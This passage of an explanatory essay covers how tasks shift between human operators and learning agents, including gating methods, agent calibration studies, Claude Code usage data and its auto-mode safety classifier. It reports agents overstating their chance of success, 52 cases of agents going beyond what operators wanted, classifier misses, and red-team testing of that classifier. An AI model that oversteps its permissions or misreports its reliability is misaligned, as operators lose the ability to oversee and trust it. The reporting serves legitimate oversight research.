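One is *novelty*. The program trains five versions of the policy on different random samples of the demonstrations and measures how much their actions disagree. The versions tend to agree in situations like those the operator has demonstrated and to disagree elsewhere. The other is *risk*,

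$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a),$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will reach its goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with a slight discount for taking longer. Risk can be high in a familiar situation, for example when a ring has jammed against the side of a peg.

The gate calls the operator if either estimate is above its threshold. It returns control when the agent's action is close to the operator's and the risk is below a lower threshold. The operator chooses a budget, the share of time steps at which the gate should call the operator, rather than setting these thresholds directly. With a budget of 1%, the program sets each threshold for calling the operator so that the corresponding estimate exceeds it in only 1% of the states the robot has already visited.

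The budget therefore controls how often the gate sends requests, not how often the agent fails. A weak agent and a strong one with the same budget will produce about the same number of requests, so that number is a poor measure of readiness. Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering the budget at night, when fewer operators may be available, which would change the number of requests even if the agent stayed the same.

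In a simulated task, a robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The agent trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 trials without help, compared with 57 for an agent trained with the operator deciding when to switch control. Some of that lead may come from extra teaching, because the operators supplied 6,840 actions under ThriftyDAgger and 4,392 when they controlled the switching, counting the initial demonstrations.

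In a further study, ten people each supervised three of these robots and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them. With ThriftyDAgger, they completed 9.2 ring placements on average and found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 5.1 placements and 21 pairs with LazyDAgger. When the participants had to decide for themselves when to switch control, the researchers told them to leave the game and watch all three robots, but they still completed only 5.1 placements. The study was small, but the results suggest that a good automatic gate can free the operator's attention without reducing the robots' output.

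### Permission in steps

With these gates, either the agent or the operator acts. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) adds levels in between. At the lowest of its four levels, the operator does the action. At the second, the agent needs approval before each action. At the third, the agent acts while the operator watches and can override it. At the highest, the agent acts unsupervised.

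The agent keeps a list of the autonomy levels it may use for each action in each situation. It also learns how the operator is likely to respond from their approvals, refusals and overrides, then plans the most efficient way to finish the task, counting the operator's effort. If a level outside the list looks more efficient, the agent has to ask permission before trying it.

Basich and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. On its first run of a repeated trip, the robot asked for approval for 46% of its actions. By the 150th run, it did 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to the operator. It needed about 275 responses from the operator to learn this, or about 375 when the trips varied.

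The program learns which level of autonomy works best given how this operator responds, so an operator who misjudges the robot can leave it at the wrong level. The robot may also be unable to detect what the operator is responding to. Suppose it can open push doors but not pull doors, and can't tell them apart. An operator who correctly approves only push doors will seem to the robot to respond at random, so it will settle on a low level of autonomy. A cursor agent that can't measure the speed of the drift would have the same problem.

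The mathematical guarantees assume that the operator responds consistently and that the robot's abilities eventually stop changing, but a learning agent's abilities keep changing. The program also gets no feedback at the unsupervised level, so it won't detect when the agent gets worse there.

### What the confidence figure means

An agent is *calibrated* if its stated chances of success match its results, for example if it succeeds in 80% of the cases that it rates at 80%. To be useful to a gate, its confidence figures also need *discrimination*, meaning that they are higher before successes than before failures. A cursor agent that succeeds in 70% of its minutes and always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't tell from its reports which minutes need help. An agent that reports 99% before every success and 98% before every failure may be badly calibrated, but a threshold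 between the two figures would separate successes from failures perfectly.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model agents' estimates of success with their actual success rates on 100 software repair tasks. After an agent wrote a code change, a second agent built on the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73% but succeeded on 35% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded on 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded on 27%.

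Errors of this size can reverse a handover decision. Under the Lego experiment's costs, with monitoring set at 50, the operator's own work costs 100. An attempt by the agent has an expected cost of 83 if its chance of success is 77%, but 138 if the chance is 22%.

The reviewing agent was also poor at telling successful changes from failed ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed change, it rated the successful one higher 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made before any work began did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, but the differences could be due to chance.

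Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made it less overconfident. But with GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad changes about equally, so a gate couldn't have separated them any better. Rescaling the original estimates calibrated them better than this instruction did. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for bad changes than for good ones, though the sample was too small to be sure of the improvement.

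Training may make an agent's confidence more reliable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding a language-model agent for confidence that matches the eventual outcome. This made its previously unreliable confidence usable as an early warning without reducing its success. The agent became better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. A cursor agent trained this way could warn that fast drift is difficult, but not that the current run is going wrong. The positive results come from fairly small models in two text-based environments.

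### Do language-model agents ask when they should?

An agent can also be capable of a subtask but lack information that only the operator has. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice when this happens. Annotators removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database queries. One query was about "quick" pit stops, without defining quick. The agent could question a simulated human, a language model that supplied a fact only if the question was about one of the gaps.

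When given all the facts, four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the queries in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for missing facts, they solved between 5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) and 39% (Claude Opus 4.6). On the software tasks, success fell from 67–85% with all the facts to 1–9% when the models had to ask.

These falls make the models' judgement look somewhat worse than it was, because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 60% chance of filling each of four gaps would fill all four only 13% of the time. The share of gaps filled is more informative. On the queries, it was 14% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 61% for Claude Opus 4.6. Slightly under half of each model's questions were irrelevant, so the models differed mainly in how many gaps they found. But every task had gaps, so the test doesn't show how often these agents would interrupt an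 operator whose instructions were complete.

Most gaps appeared only once the work had started. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the query but not explore the database, the share of gaps it filled fell from 61% to 11%. Checking for missing information only at handover would therefore miss most of it. A novelty check may not help either, because a vague instruction can look familiar. Trinh and colleagues did improve a smaller model's questions and its success by rewarding it for asking good questions.

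### Records that flatter the agent

The operator can look at the agent's record instead of relying on its confidence, but the record covers only the work that the gate lets the agent handle. Suppose the cursor agent meets 1,000 one-minute stretches of drift. It accepts 800 easy ones, fails in 8 of them, and passes 200 hard ones to the operator. Its recorded failure rate is 1%. If it would have failed in 80 of the hard ones, its failure rate over all 1,000 would be 8.8%. An operator who took 1% as the agent's general failure rate and switched off the gate would see almost nine times as many failures as expected.

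ThriftyDAgger reports a similar gap. With the gate on and an operator available, the robot and operator together threaded the ring in 20 of 20 trials, while the robot alone did so in 73 of 100.

The 1% figure still applies after a handover if the gate stays on and keeps accepting the same kinds of cases. To learn how the agent handles other kinds of cases, somebody has to test it on them, either in simulation or with the operator ready to take over. An easier method is to let the operator handle the hard cases and record what the agent would have done, as LazyDAgger does when deciding whether to return control. This compares individual actions but can't show what would have happened after the agent's mistakes.

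Interventions can also hide failures. If the operator takes the stick just before the cursor leaves its box, the record may show a success. Counting every intervention as a failure is safer, though the agent would sometimes have succeeded without help.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the agent fails with the same probability $p$ in every trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

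$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the failure rate were above this bound, $n$ trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Six trials without a failure are enough to support a success rate above 60%, which justified the watched attempt described at the start of this section. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, or about 475 if one fails. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 trials with the operator's help, but its failure rate with that help could still be as high as 14%.

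The trials have to be independent. Three hundred consecutive seconds of tracking don't count as 300 trials, because each second closely resembles the one before. If each trial is a separate minute with a fresh starting position and drift, 300 trials take five hours, and somebody has to watch them all. Those hours can still save the operator some work, since watching a successful attempt can take less effort than doing the task, but the operator has to keep monitoring until all the trials are complete.

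Retraining resets the count of valid trials, because the earlier trials tested a different policy. In one of Chernova and Veloso's driving runs, the agent had few collisions after 500 demonstrations because it mostly drove on the empty left shoulder. After another 100, it had moved to the centre lane but had not learned to avoid traffic, and it spent 38.8% of the time in contact with other cars. Their program retrained the policy after every ten new demonstrations, and ThriftyDAgger retrains after every attempt at the task, so neither agent could accumulate many valid trials while it was learning. The operator has to stop the training to collect 300 of them.

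Discarding every old trial after a small update may be too strict, since most of the agent's behaviour may be unchanged. But somebody has to check whether it has changed, for instance by running the new version on a stored set of past situations. This takes little effort in simulation, though it covers only the situations in that set.

The trial count also starts over when conditions change. For the cursor agent, a 1% bound at each of four drift speeds would take 1,200 trials in total. The operator could instead hand over control only when the drift is slow, use a gate that returns control when the drift speeds up, and test the other speeds later.

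## How does the division of work move as person and agent gain experience?

An operator who has watched 300 one-minute trials of the cursor agent has also had five hours of practice at supervising it. They may have learned which drifts it handles well and how long they can look at the gauges before they have to attend to the cursor. The division of work therefore depends on what both the operator and the agent have learned, and when one of them changes, what the other has learned can become outdated.

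### A pilot and a copilot

*Learned human-agent decision-making, communication and joint action in a virtual reality environment* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2019) describes a small case in which both the person and the agent learn. The person, called the pilot, wore a virtual-reality headset and stood on a platform with six coloured balls, or "fruit", around its edge. As each fruit ripened, it went through a sequence of colours and its value in points rose and fell like a wave. The pilot harvested a fruit by touching it with the right hand, and gained or lost points depending on its value at that moment. The link between colour and value changed with every three-minute trial, so the pilot had to keep learning which colours to pick.

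The learning agent, or copilot, could detect the colours but couldn't harvest. The pilot taught it by touching a fruit with the left hand. The fruit disappeared without affecting the score, and the copilot updated its estimate of the value of fruit with that hue and saturation. The simulation supplied the true value, so the pilot chose the fruit but didn't need to know its value. Each lesson still used up a fruit that the pilot could have harvested, much as a demonstration takes effort in ADL.

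The copilot signalled to the pilot with a different sound for each fruit. With fixed cues, it played the sound whenever it estimated that the fruit's value was above zero. With learned cues, it chose whether to play the sound, and its reward was the points that the pilot then gained or lost on that fruit. The copilot became more likely to play a cue at that estimated value after a gain, and less likely after a loss, for example because the pilot reached the fruit after its peak. Learned cues could therefore adapt to a slow pilot, unlike fixed cues.

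This adaptation was crude because the copilot's choice depended only on the estimated value at that moment. A fruit can have the same value while it ripens and while it spoils, but a slow pilot will gain from a ripening fruit and may lose from a spoiling one. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that a more complex copilot could time its cues better.

The simulated world also had nights of about 20 seconds, when the pilot could see the shapes of the fruit but not their colours. The copilot's perception didn't change. The pilot could judge ripeness without help in daylight, but only the copilot could judge it at night, so this subtask moved back and forth between them several times in a few minutes.

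The pilot foraged more at night with either copilot than without one. They also made mistakes while learning to interpret the sounds, especially in the dark and at less familiar fruit positions. The researchers recalculated the scores without the harvests that lost points, and the new totals suggested that a copilot with learned cues could work well once the pilot and copilot had both learned more. But this also excluded any mistakes that the cues caused.

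The only participant was a co-author. They completed three trials without a copilot, then three with fixed cues and three with learned cues, so practice could explain some of the differences. The study shows that two learners can teach each other within minutes, but it can't establish which kind of cue is better.

### When a better agent makes the team worse

In a longer partnership, the agent may change after the person has learned its weaknesses. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of such a change in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They paid online workers to sort 150 simulated objects into defective and not defective with help from an AI system. For each object, a worker could accept the AI's answer or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost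 16 cents.

Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted would earn nothing on average. But its errors followed a pattern. If it failed on every blue square, for example, a worker who noticed could use "compute" for those and accept everything else.

After 75 objects, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For some workers, the new version made no new errors (for example, it failed only on small blue squares). For others, it failed on objects that the old version had handled correctly. Workers who received the first kind of update did better than workers with no update, while those who received the second kind did worse, even though their Marvin had become more accurate.

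The table shows how large this effect could be, based on the payments. It gives average earnings per object in the worst case, where all the updated version's errors fall on objects the worker had learned to trust.

| Version of Marvin | Worker keeps the old rule | Worker knows the new errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% right, no update | 3.2 cents | 3.2 cents |
| 85% right, no new errors | 3.2 cents | 3.4 cents |
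| 85% right, all errors new | 0.2 cents | 3.4 cents |

A worker who keeps the old rule accepts 80% of the objects. In the bottom row, 65% of all objects are accepted and right, and 15% are accepted and wrong, which gives $0.65 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 0.2$ cents per object. The worker can eventually earn slightly more than before, but first has to find out where the errors now occur, losing 16 cents for each wrong object accepted.

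The same thing could happen with the cursor. Suppose the agent used to fail in fast drift, so the operator watches it during fast drift and turns to the gauges during slow drift. Retraining fixes most of the fast-drift failures but introduces a few in slow drift. The agent now fails less often overall, but more of its failures happen while the operator is looking at the gauges.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

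$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\text{cases that both } h_1 \text{ and } h_2 \text{ get right}}{\text{cases that } h_1 \text{ gets right}}.$$

A score of 1 means no new errors. To measure compatibility under ordinary training, they trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, using data on criminal reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The second always predicted better by a standard measure, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a simple statistical model of hospital deaths, whose second version got wrong 60% of the cases the first had got right.

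Developers can reduce new errors by adding a penalty to the training objective when the new version does badly on cases the old one got right. In these three domains, a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of performance, while a heavy one reduced performance noticeably. Developers could also teach operators what has changed, but Bansal and colleagues doubt this is practical when updates are frequent or a change is hard to summarise. It would be especially difficult with an agent that retrains as often as Chernova and Veloso's.

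### How experienced operators supervise a coding agent

Much larger records exist for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The operator types a request, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic calls each stretch a turn. The agent's skill changes mainly through new models and product updates, so one operator's corrections don't train it the way they train the cursor agent.

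In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), operators who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced operators also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, with new operators approving each action in advance and experienced ones letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In Basich and colleagues' system, this would be a move from the second level of autonomy to the third. The interpretation is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't prove that experienced operators watch closely, because someone who approves every action can stop the agent at a prompt and has less need to interrupt. Anthropic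 also notes that experienced operators may take on harder work, which would need more human input anyway.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced operators let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. This figure doesn't measure how many of those turns they watched. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so many probably needed no correction.

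Anthropic reports the length of turns, the stretches in which the agent works unsupervised, by date rather than by the operator's experience. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January.

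The agent also affects how much it does alone by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than operators interrupted it. It made 35% of its stops to offer a choice between approaches. Operators most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). In about one in seven interruptions, operators chose to take the work back, either because they had received enough help to continue alone (7%) or because they wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing (7%).

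Anthropic was measuring its own product, which it has a commercial interest in presenting as safe to leave running. Its model Claude also rated how complex each task was and sorted the reasons for stopping. The researchers could not inspect the underlying sessions because of privacy rules, though they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Nearly all the sessions involved software, where an operator can often test the result instead of watching the work. Operators in law or medicine may need as much expertise to check an answer as to produce one, so they may hand over work more slowly.

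### Who decides what

Using an agent for hundreds of sessions is different from knowing the task well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines task knowledge in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. The decisions were about planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) or execution (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

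On average, operators made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. For example, an accountant might decide which reconciliation rules a program must enforce and leave the code to the agent. The agent took about eight actions per turn when operators made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

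Claude also rated each operator's expertise at the specific task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words.

Much of that gap comes from other differences between the sessions. After controlling for the kind and value of the work, the month, the operator's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found that each step up in expertise went with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% more in the raw figures. The same calculation for output gives about 63% more words, compared with more than five times as many in the raw figures.

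Experts were also more successful. Sessions rated as novice ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The operator's own knowledge is therefore still useful when the agent handles the execution, at least for now. But Claude judged expertise partly by how precisely people framed their directions and whether they corrected the agent, so an operator may have looked more expert because the session happened to go well.

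The mix of work changed over those seven months. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. This could be the pattern from the cursor example, in which an operator hands over one subtask and turns to another, but new operators who came to Claude Code for different work would produce the same figures.

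### Putting a classifier at the gate

An operator who approves each action before the agent takes it is working at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026, requiring approval before it ran most commands or changed files. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that operators approved 93% of requests for approval and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an approval rate of 97%.

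Many operators had already written rules that let chosen commands run without a permission prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands, which control the computer directly. Some 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed general-purpose interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can run other commands. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off.

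In auto mode, a separate AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the operator. Before each action, Claude Code first applies any specific rules the operator has set, but ignores very broad ones, which would let risky commands skip the check. Actions that only read information, and edits to files in the project folder, mostly go ahead without review. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including most shell commands and anything that sends data elsewhere.

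In the version Anthropic described in March, the classifier worked in two stages. A fast first stage gave a yes-or-no answer and was biased towards blocking. If it flagged an action, a slower second stage reasoned about the same information and could overrule the first. The classifier received the operator's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to a bad decision. It also didn't receive the contents of files or web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions.

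The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions that Anthropic treated as harmless, all taken by its employees' agents. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but also let through a larger share of dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its operator wanted, the classifier's miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

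In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the operator had agreed to it. An operator might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic said the 17% miss rate was an improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

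The classifier also changes over time. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it with artificial attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but let through about 2% of the ones it had caught. Its compatibility with the old version on these attacks, by Bansal and colleagues' measure, was therefore about 0.98. An operator who had learned what the old version would stop could mostly still rely on that knowledge.

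### When the operator gets the decision back

Unlike ThriftyDAgger's gate, auto mode usually lets the agent try another approach before calling the operator. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code goes back to asking the operator only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes once the operator approves the waiting action.

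At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 blocks by chance. But false blocks can cluster. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the operator's systems, such as which storage sites belong to the company. The operator then gets the decision back even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

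Sometimes no operator is there to answer, such as when the agent runs in an automated process. In the March version, Claude Code ended such a run after repeated blocks. In later versions, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, unless the operator's instructions call for them. In the February data, asking these questions was one way the agent limited its own autonomy. Switching to auto mode, where a classifier handles approvals, therefore removes some of the agent's requests for help as well as the approval prompts.

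Auto mode launched in March as an optional feature that needed an administrator's approval (Help Net Security, *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, 2026). On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions, except for people who had set a different default. Later versions made it the default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

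To support the change, the company compared sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the operator hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These aren't the rates of harm in ordinary use, because the comparison includes only flagged sessions. Operators also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects or clearer instructions. Such differences may also have affected Anthropic's finding that auto mode users in companies submitted about 25% more code changes.

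### Why operators let the agent do more

Better agents probably explain part of the shift. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An operator's 750th session also comes later than their tenth, often with a newer model, so the difference in auto-approval between the two sessions may partly reflect the newer model. But the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, and Anthropic argues that they should have jumped with each release if capability were the only cause.

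Operators may also have learned what the agent could already do. Their trust is justified if they relax their checks only where the agent is reliable. They may be checking selectively, since they rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to act. This fits the finding that operators keep most of the planning decisions. However, people often reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

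Habit can produce the same approval rate as justified trust. If 97% of requests are harmless, an operator who judges every request correctly will approve 97%, but so will one who stops reading and rejects 3% at random. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably routine. Its evidence that operators approve out of habit includes an experiment in which most of 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command.

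Before August, Claude Code started new operators with manual approval by default, so some of the rise from 20% to over 40% may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start. Since August, new operators have started in auto mode whether or not they trust the agent, so comparing approval rates from before and after the change can't show whether trust has grown.

The experienced operators may also have differed from newer users from the start. The February comparison covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been comfortable with automation from their first session, while those who disliked it may have left. The number of users also doubled between January and mid-February, which Anthropic suggests is one reason the longest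 turns became shorter. Cautious newcomers could lower average autonomy even if every existing operator was handing over more.

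## Does handing over a subtask lower the operator's workload?

Handing cursor control to the agent frees the operator from steering, but they may still have to instruct the agent, watch it, check its results and correct its mistakes. They or their employer may also fill the freed time with other work. Whether the operator's mental workload falls depends on how much of this work they do, and sometimes on how researchers measure workload.

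### Measuring workload

The NASA battery's workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Many researchers skip the fifteen comparisons used to weight its six ratings and take a plain average instead, which can affect whether a handover appears to lower workload. Suppose an operator rates mental demand at 80, time pressure at 70, effort at 60, performance at 40 (a high number means poor performance), frustration at 30 and physical demand at 20. The plain average is 50. If the operator picks mental demand in five of the comparisons, time pressure in four, effort in three, performance in two, frustration in one and physical demand in none, the weighted average is about 65. If a handover then reduces only the physical demand rating, to 0, the plain average falls by about 3 points and the weighted average stays the same.

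Another way to measure workload is to give the operator a second task and score it. The better they do on it, the more capacity the main task presumably leaves them. This only works if researchers also score the main task, because an operator can do well on the second task by neglecting the main one.

Researchers can also record signals from the body. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments in which harder tasks went with stronger slow theta rhythms and weaker, somewhat faster alpha rhythms. An eye tracker shows where the operator is looking, but not how hard they are thinking. Both methods work continuously without interrupting the task. However, blinks, speech and movement disturb the EEG signal, and researchers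 have to calibrate the software for each person.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same handover. If an operator tries harder, their effort rating may rise while their second-task score stays steady. An agent that keeps interrupting may raise the operator's frustration rating even if it leaves them more spare capacity. An EEG reading also covers seconds, while a questionnaire often covers a whole session. Each type of measure is more sensitive at some levels of workload than at others, according to *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* (Dehais, Lafont and colleagues, 2020). The paper also describes workload as an interaction between a task's demands and a person's abilities, so the same handover could lower a novice's workload but barely change an expert's.

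### Which subtasks compete for the same capacity

Wickens's multiple resource theory separates spatial from verbal processing, seeing from hearing, and perceiving and thinking from responding. The more of these resources two subtasks share, the more they interfere with each other. For the NASA battery, the theory implies roughly the following.

| What the operator does | Sense | Kind of information | Response |
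|---|---|---|---|
| Steers the cursor | Sight | Spatial | Continuous, by hand |
| Watches the agent steer | Sight | Spatial | None unless the agent fails |
| Checks gauges and lights | Sight | Mostly spatial | Occasional key press |
| Handles radio messages | Hearing, then sight | Verbal | Retuning by hand |

A handover frees the operator's hand immediately, but their eyes are still occupied until they stop watching the cursor. At first, the operator should therefore find it easier to retune the radio but not much easier to catch gauge faults. The theory also predicts a larger benefit for the gauges, which comes only once the operator starts looking away from the cursor.

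Reviewing an agent's code involves reading, so it competes with reading or writing other code. A developer who has an agent write one program in order to write another must review the first while writing the second, and these subtasks need much the same mental resources.

Dehais and colleagues doubt that limited resources can explain everything. People's minds wander while they watch a machine, which is hard to explain as a shortage of capacity because watching demands little. People with more working memory are also no less likely to miss an unexpected sight or sound when they are busy. The theory is useful for guessing which subtasks will interfere with each other, but it can't predict how well a particular operator will cope.

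### What remains after a handover

An operator who hands over a subtask usually keeps four kinds of work:

- instructing, which means telling the agent what to do and under what limits;
- monitoring, which happens while the agent works;
- reviewing, which means checking a finished result;
- repairing, which means correcting the result or redoing it.

The mix of work left to the operator depends on the subtask. When an agent steers a cursor, errors must be corrected immediately, so the operator mostly monitors. A programming agent can work unwatched for twenty minutes, and the operator can test the result afterwards, so the operator mostly instructs and reviews.

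As the agent learns, the operator has less to repair, whether or not they notice the improvement. But even when the agent is nearly perfect, monitoring and reviewing take less time only if the operator decides to check less. An operator who checks less may miss failures.

### How many agents can one person run?

Robotics researchers have a simple estimate of how much attention an agent leaves free. The *neglect time* is how long an agent can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The *interaction time* is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* describes a formula based on these two times as an upper limit on the number of identical, independent robots that one person can control:

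$$\text{number of agents} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1.$$

Suppose the neglect time is 12 minutes and the interaction time is 3 minutes. After dealing with one agent, the operator has 12 minutes before returning to it, which is enough time for four others, so the operator can handle five agents in total. If the operator also has to review each agent's work, and this doubles the interaction time to 6 minutes, the 12 minutes are enough for only two others, and the total falls to three.

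The same two times give the share of the operator's time that one agent takes:

$$\frac{\text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{neglect time}} = \frac{3}{3+12} = 20\%.$$

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this kind of measure the robot's attention demand. With five agents, the share is 100%. The formula therefore gives the point at which the operator has no free time, which is a poor target for reducing workload.

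The formula also assumes that agents need help one at a time, but in practice two may need it at once. Suppose agents run for an average of 12 minutes before needing help, and helping one takes an average of 3 minutes. Suppose also that both times vary at random, with each running agent equally likely to need help in any minute. A standard queueing calculation shows that an operator with five agents is then idle for a fifth of the time, while an agent that needs help waits almost 4 minutes on average for the operator. Only about 3.2 of the five agents are running at any moment, compared with four if they never needed help at the same time.

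The calculation also leaves out switching time. If the operator needs a minute to work out what each agent has been doing, the interaction time rises to 4 minutes and the limit drops from five agents to four. Very short neglect times may be useless for the same reason, since five seconds is too short to get anything else done. In CBS News' *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?*, the consultant Jack Downey describes AI tasks that take five seconds, 50 seconds or five minutes, while he works in several windows and keeps "changing gears".

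The formula also assumes that the agent needs no attention during its neglect time, although an agent that can work alone may still need watching. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead base their version on activity time, which is how long a robot can keep working before it needs a new command. A cursor agent might need no commands for an hour but still need a glance every ten seconds. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a model that they report is more accurate than the commonly used ones based on neglect time.

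With a learning agent, both neglect time and interaction time can change. Neglect time should grow with training, and interaction time may shrink as the operator gets used to the agent. But an update that introduces new errors can shorten neglect time without the operator knowing.

### Handing over at the busiest moment

The formula counts every minute of help equally, but a minute is worth more when the operator is overloaded. In *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) tested this with 31 people in a driving simulator. The car kept to 70 km/h, so the participants only had to steer. Six times in each drive of about six minutes, a beep signalled them to change a CD, which forced them to look away from the road.

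Each participant drove under three arrangements. In the first, they always steered. In the second, they steered until an eye tracker detected that they had looked away for 1.5 seconds. The automation then steered until they had looked back for about 4.5 seconds. The third reversed the roles, so the automation steered until the driver looked away and then gave them the wheel.

| Median result | Driver always steers | Automation steers when driver looks away | Driver has to steer after looking away |
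|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| CD task score (out of 10) | 8.50 | 9.00 | 8.67 |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |

The automation steered for 22% of the time in the second arrangement and 76% in the third. Yet the second reduced the median workload by 15 points, and the third didn't reduce it at all. In the third, the automation steered when drivers had little else to do and gave the steering back when they were holding a CD. Many cars with partial automation also returned control to inattentive drivers, to discourage them from relying on it too much.

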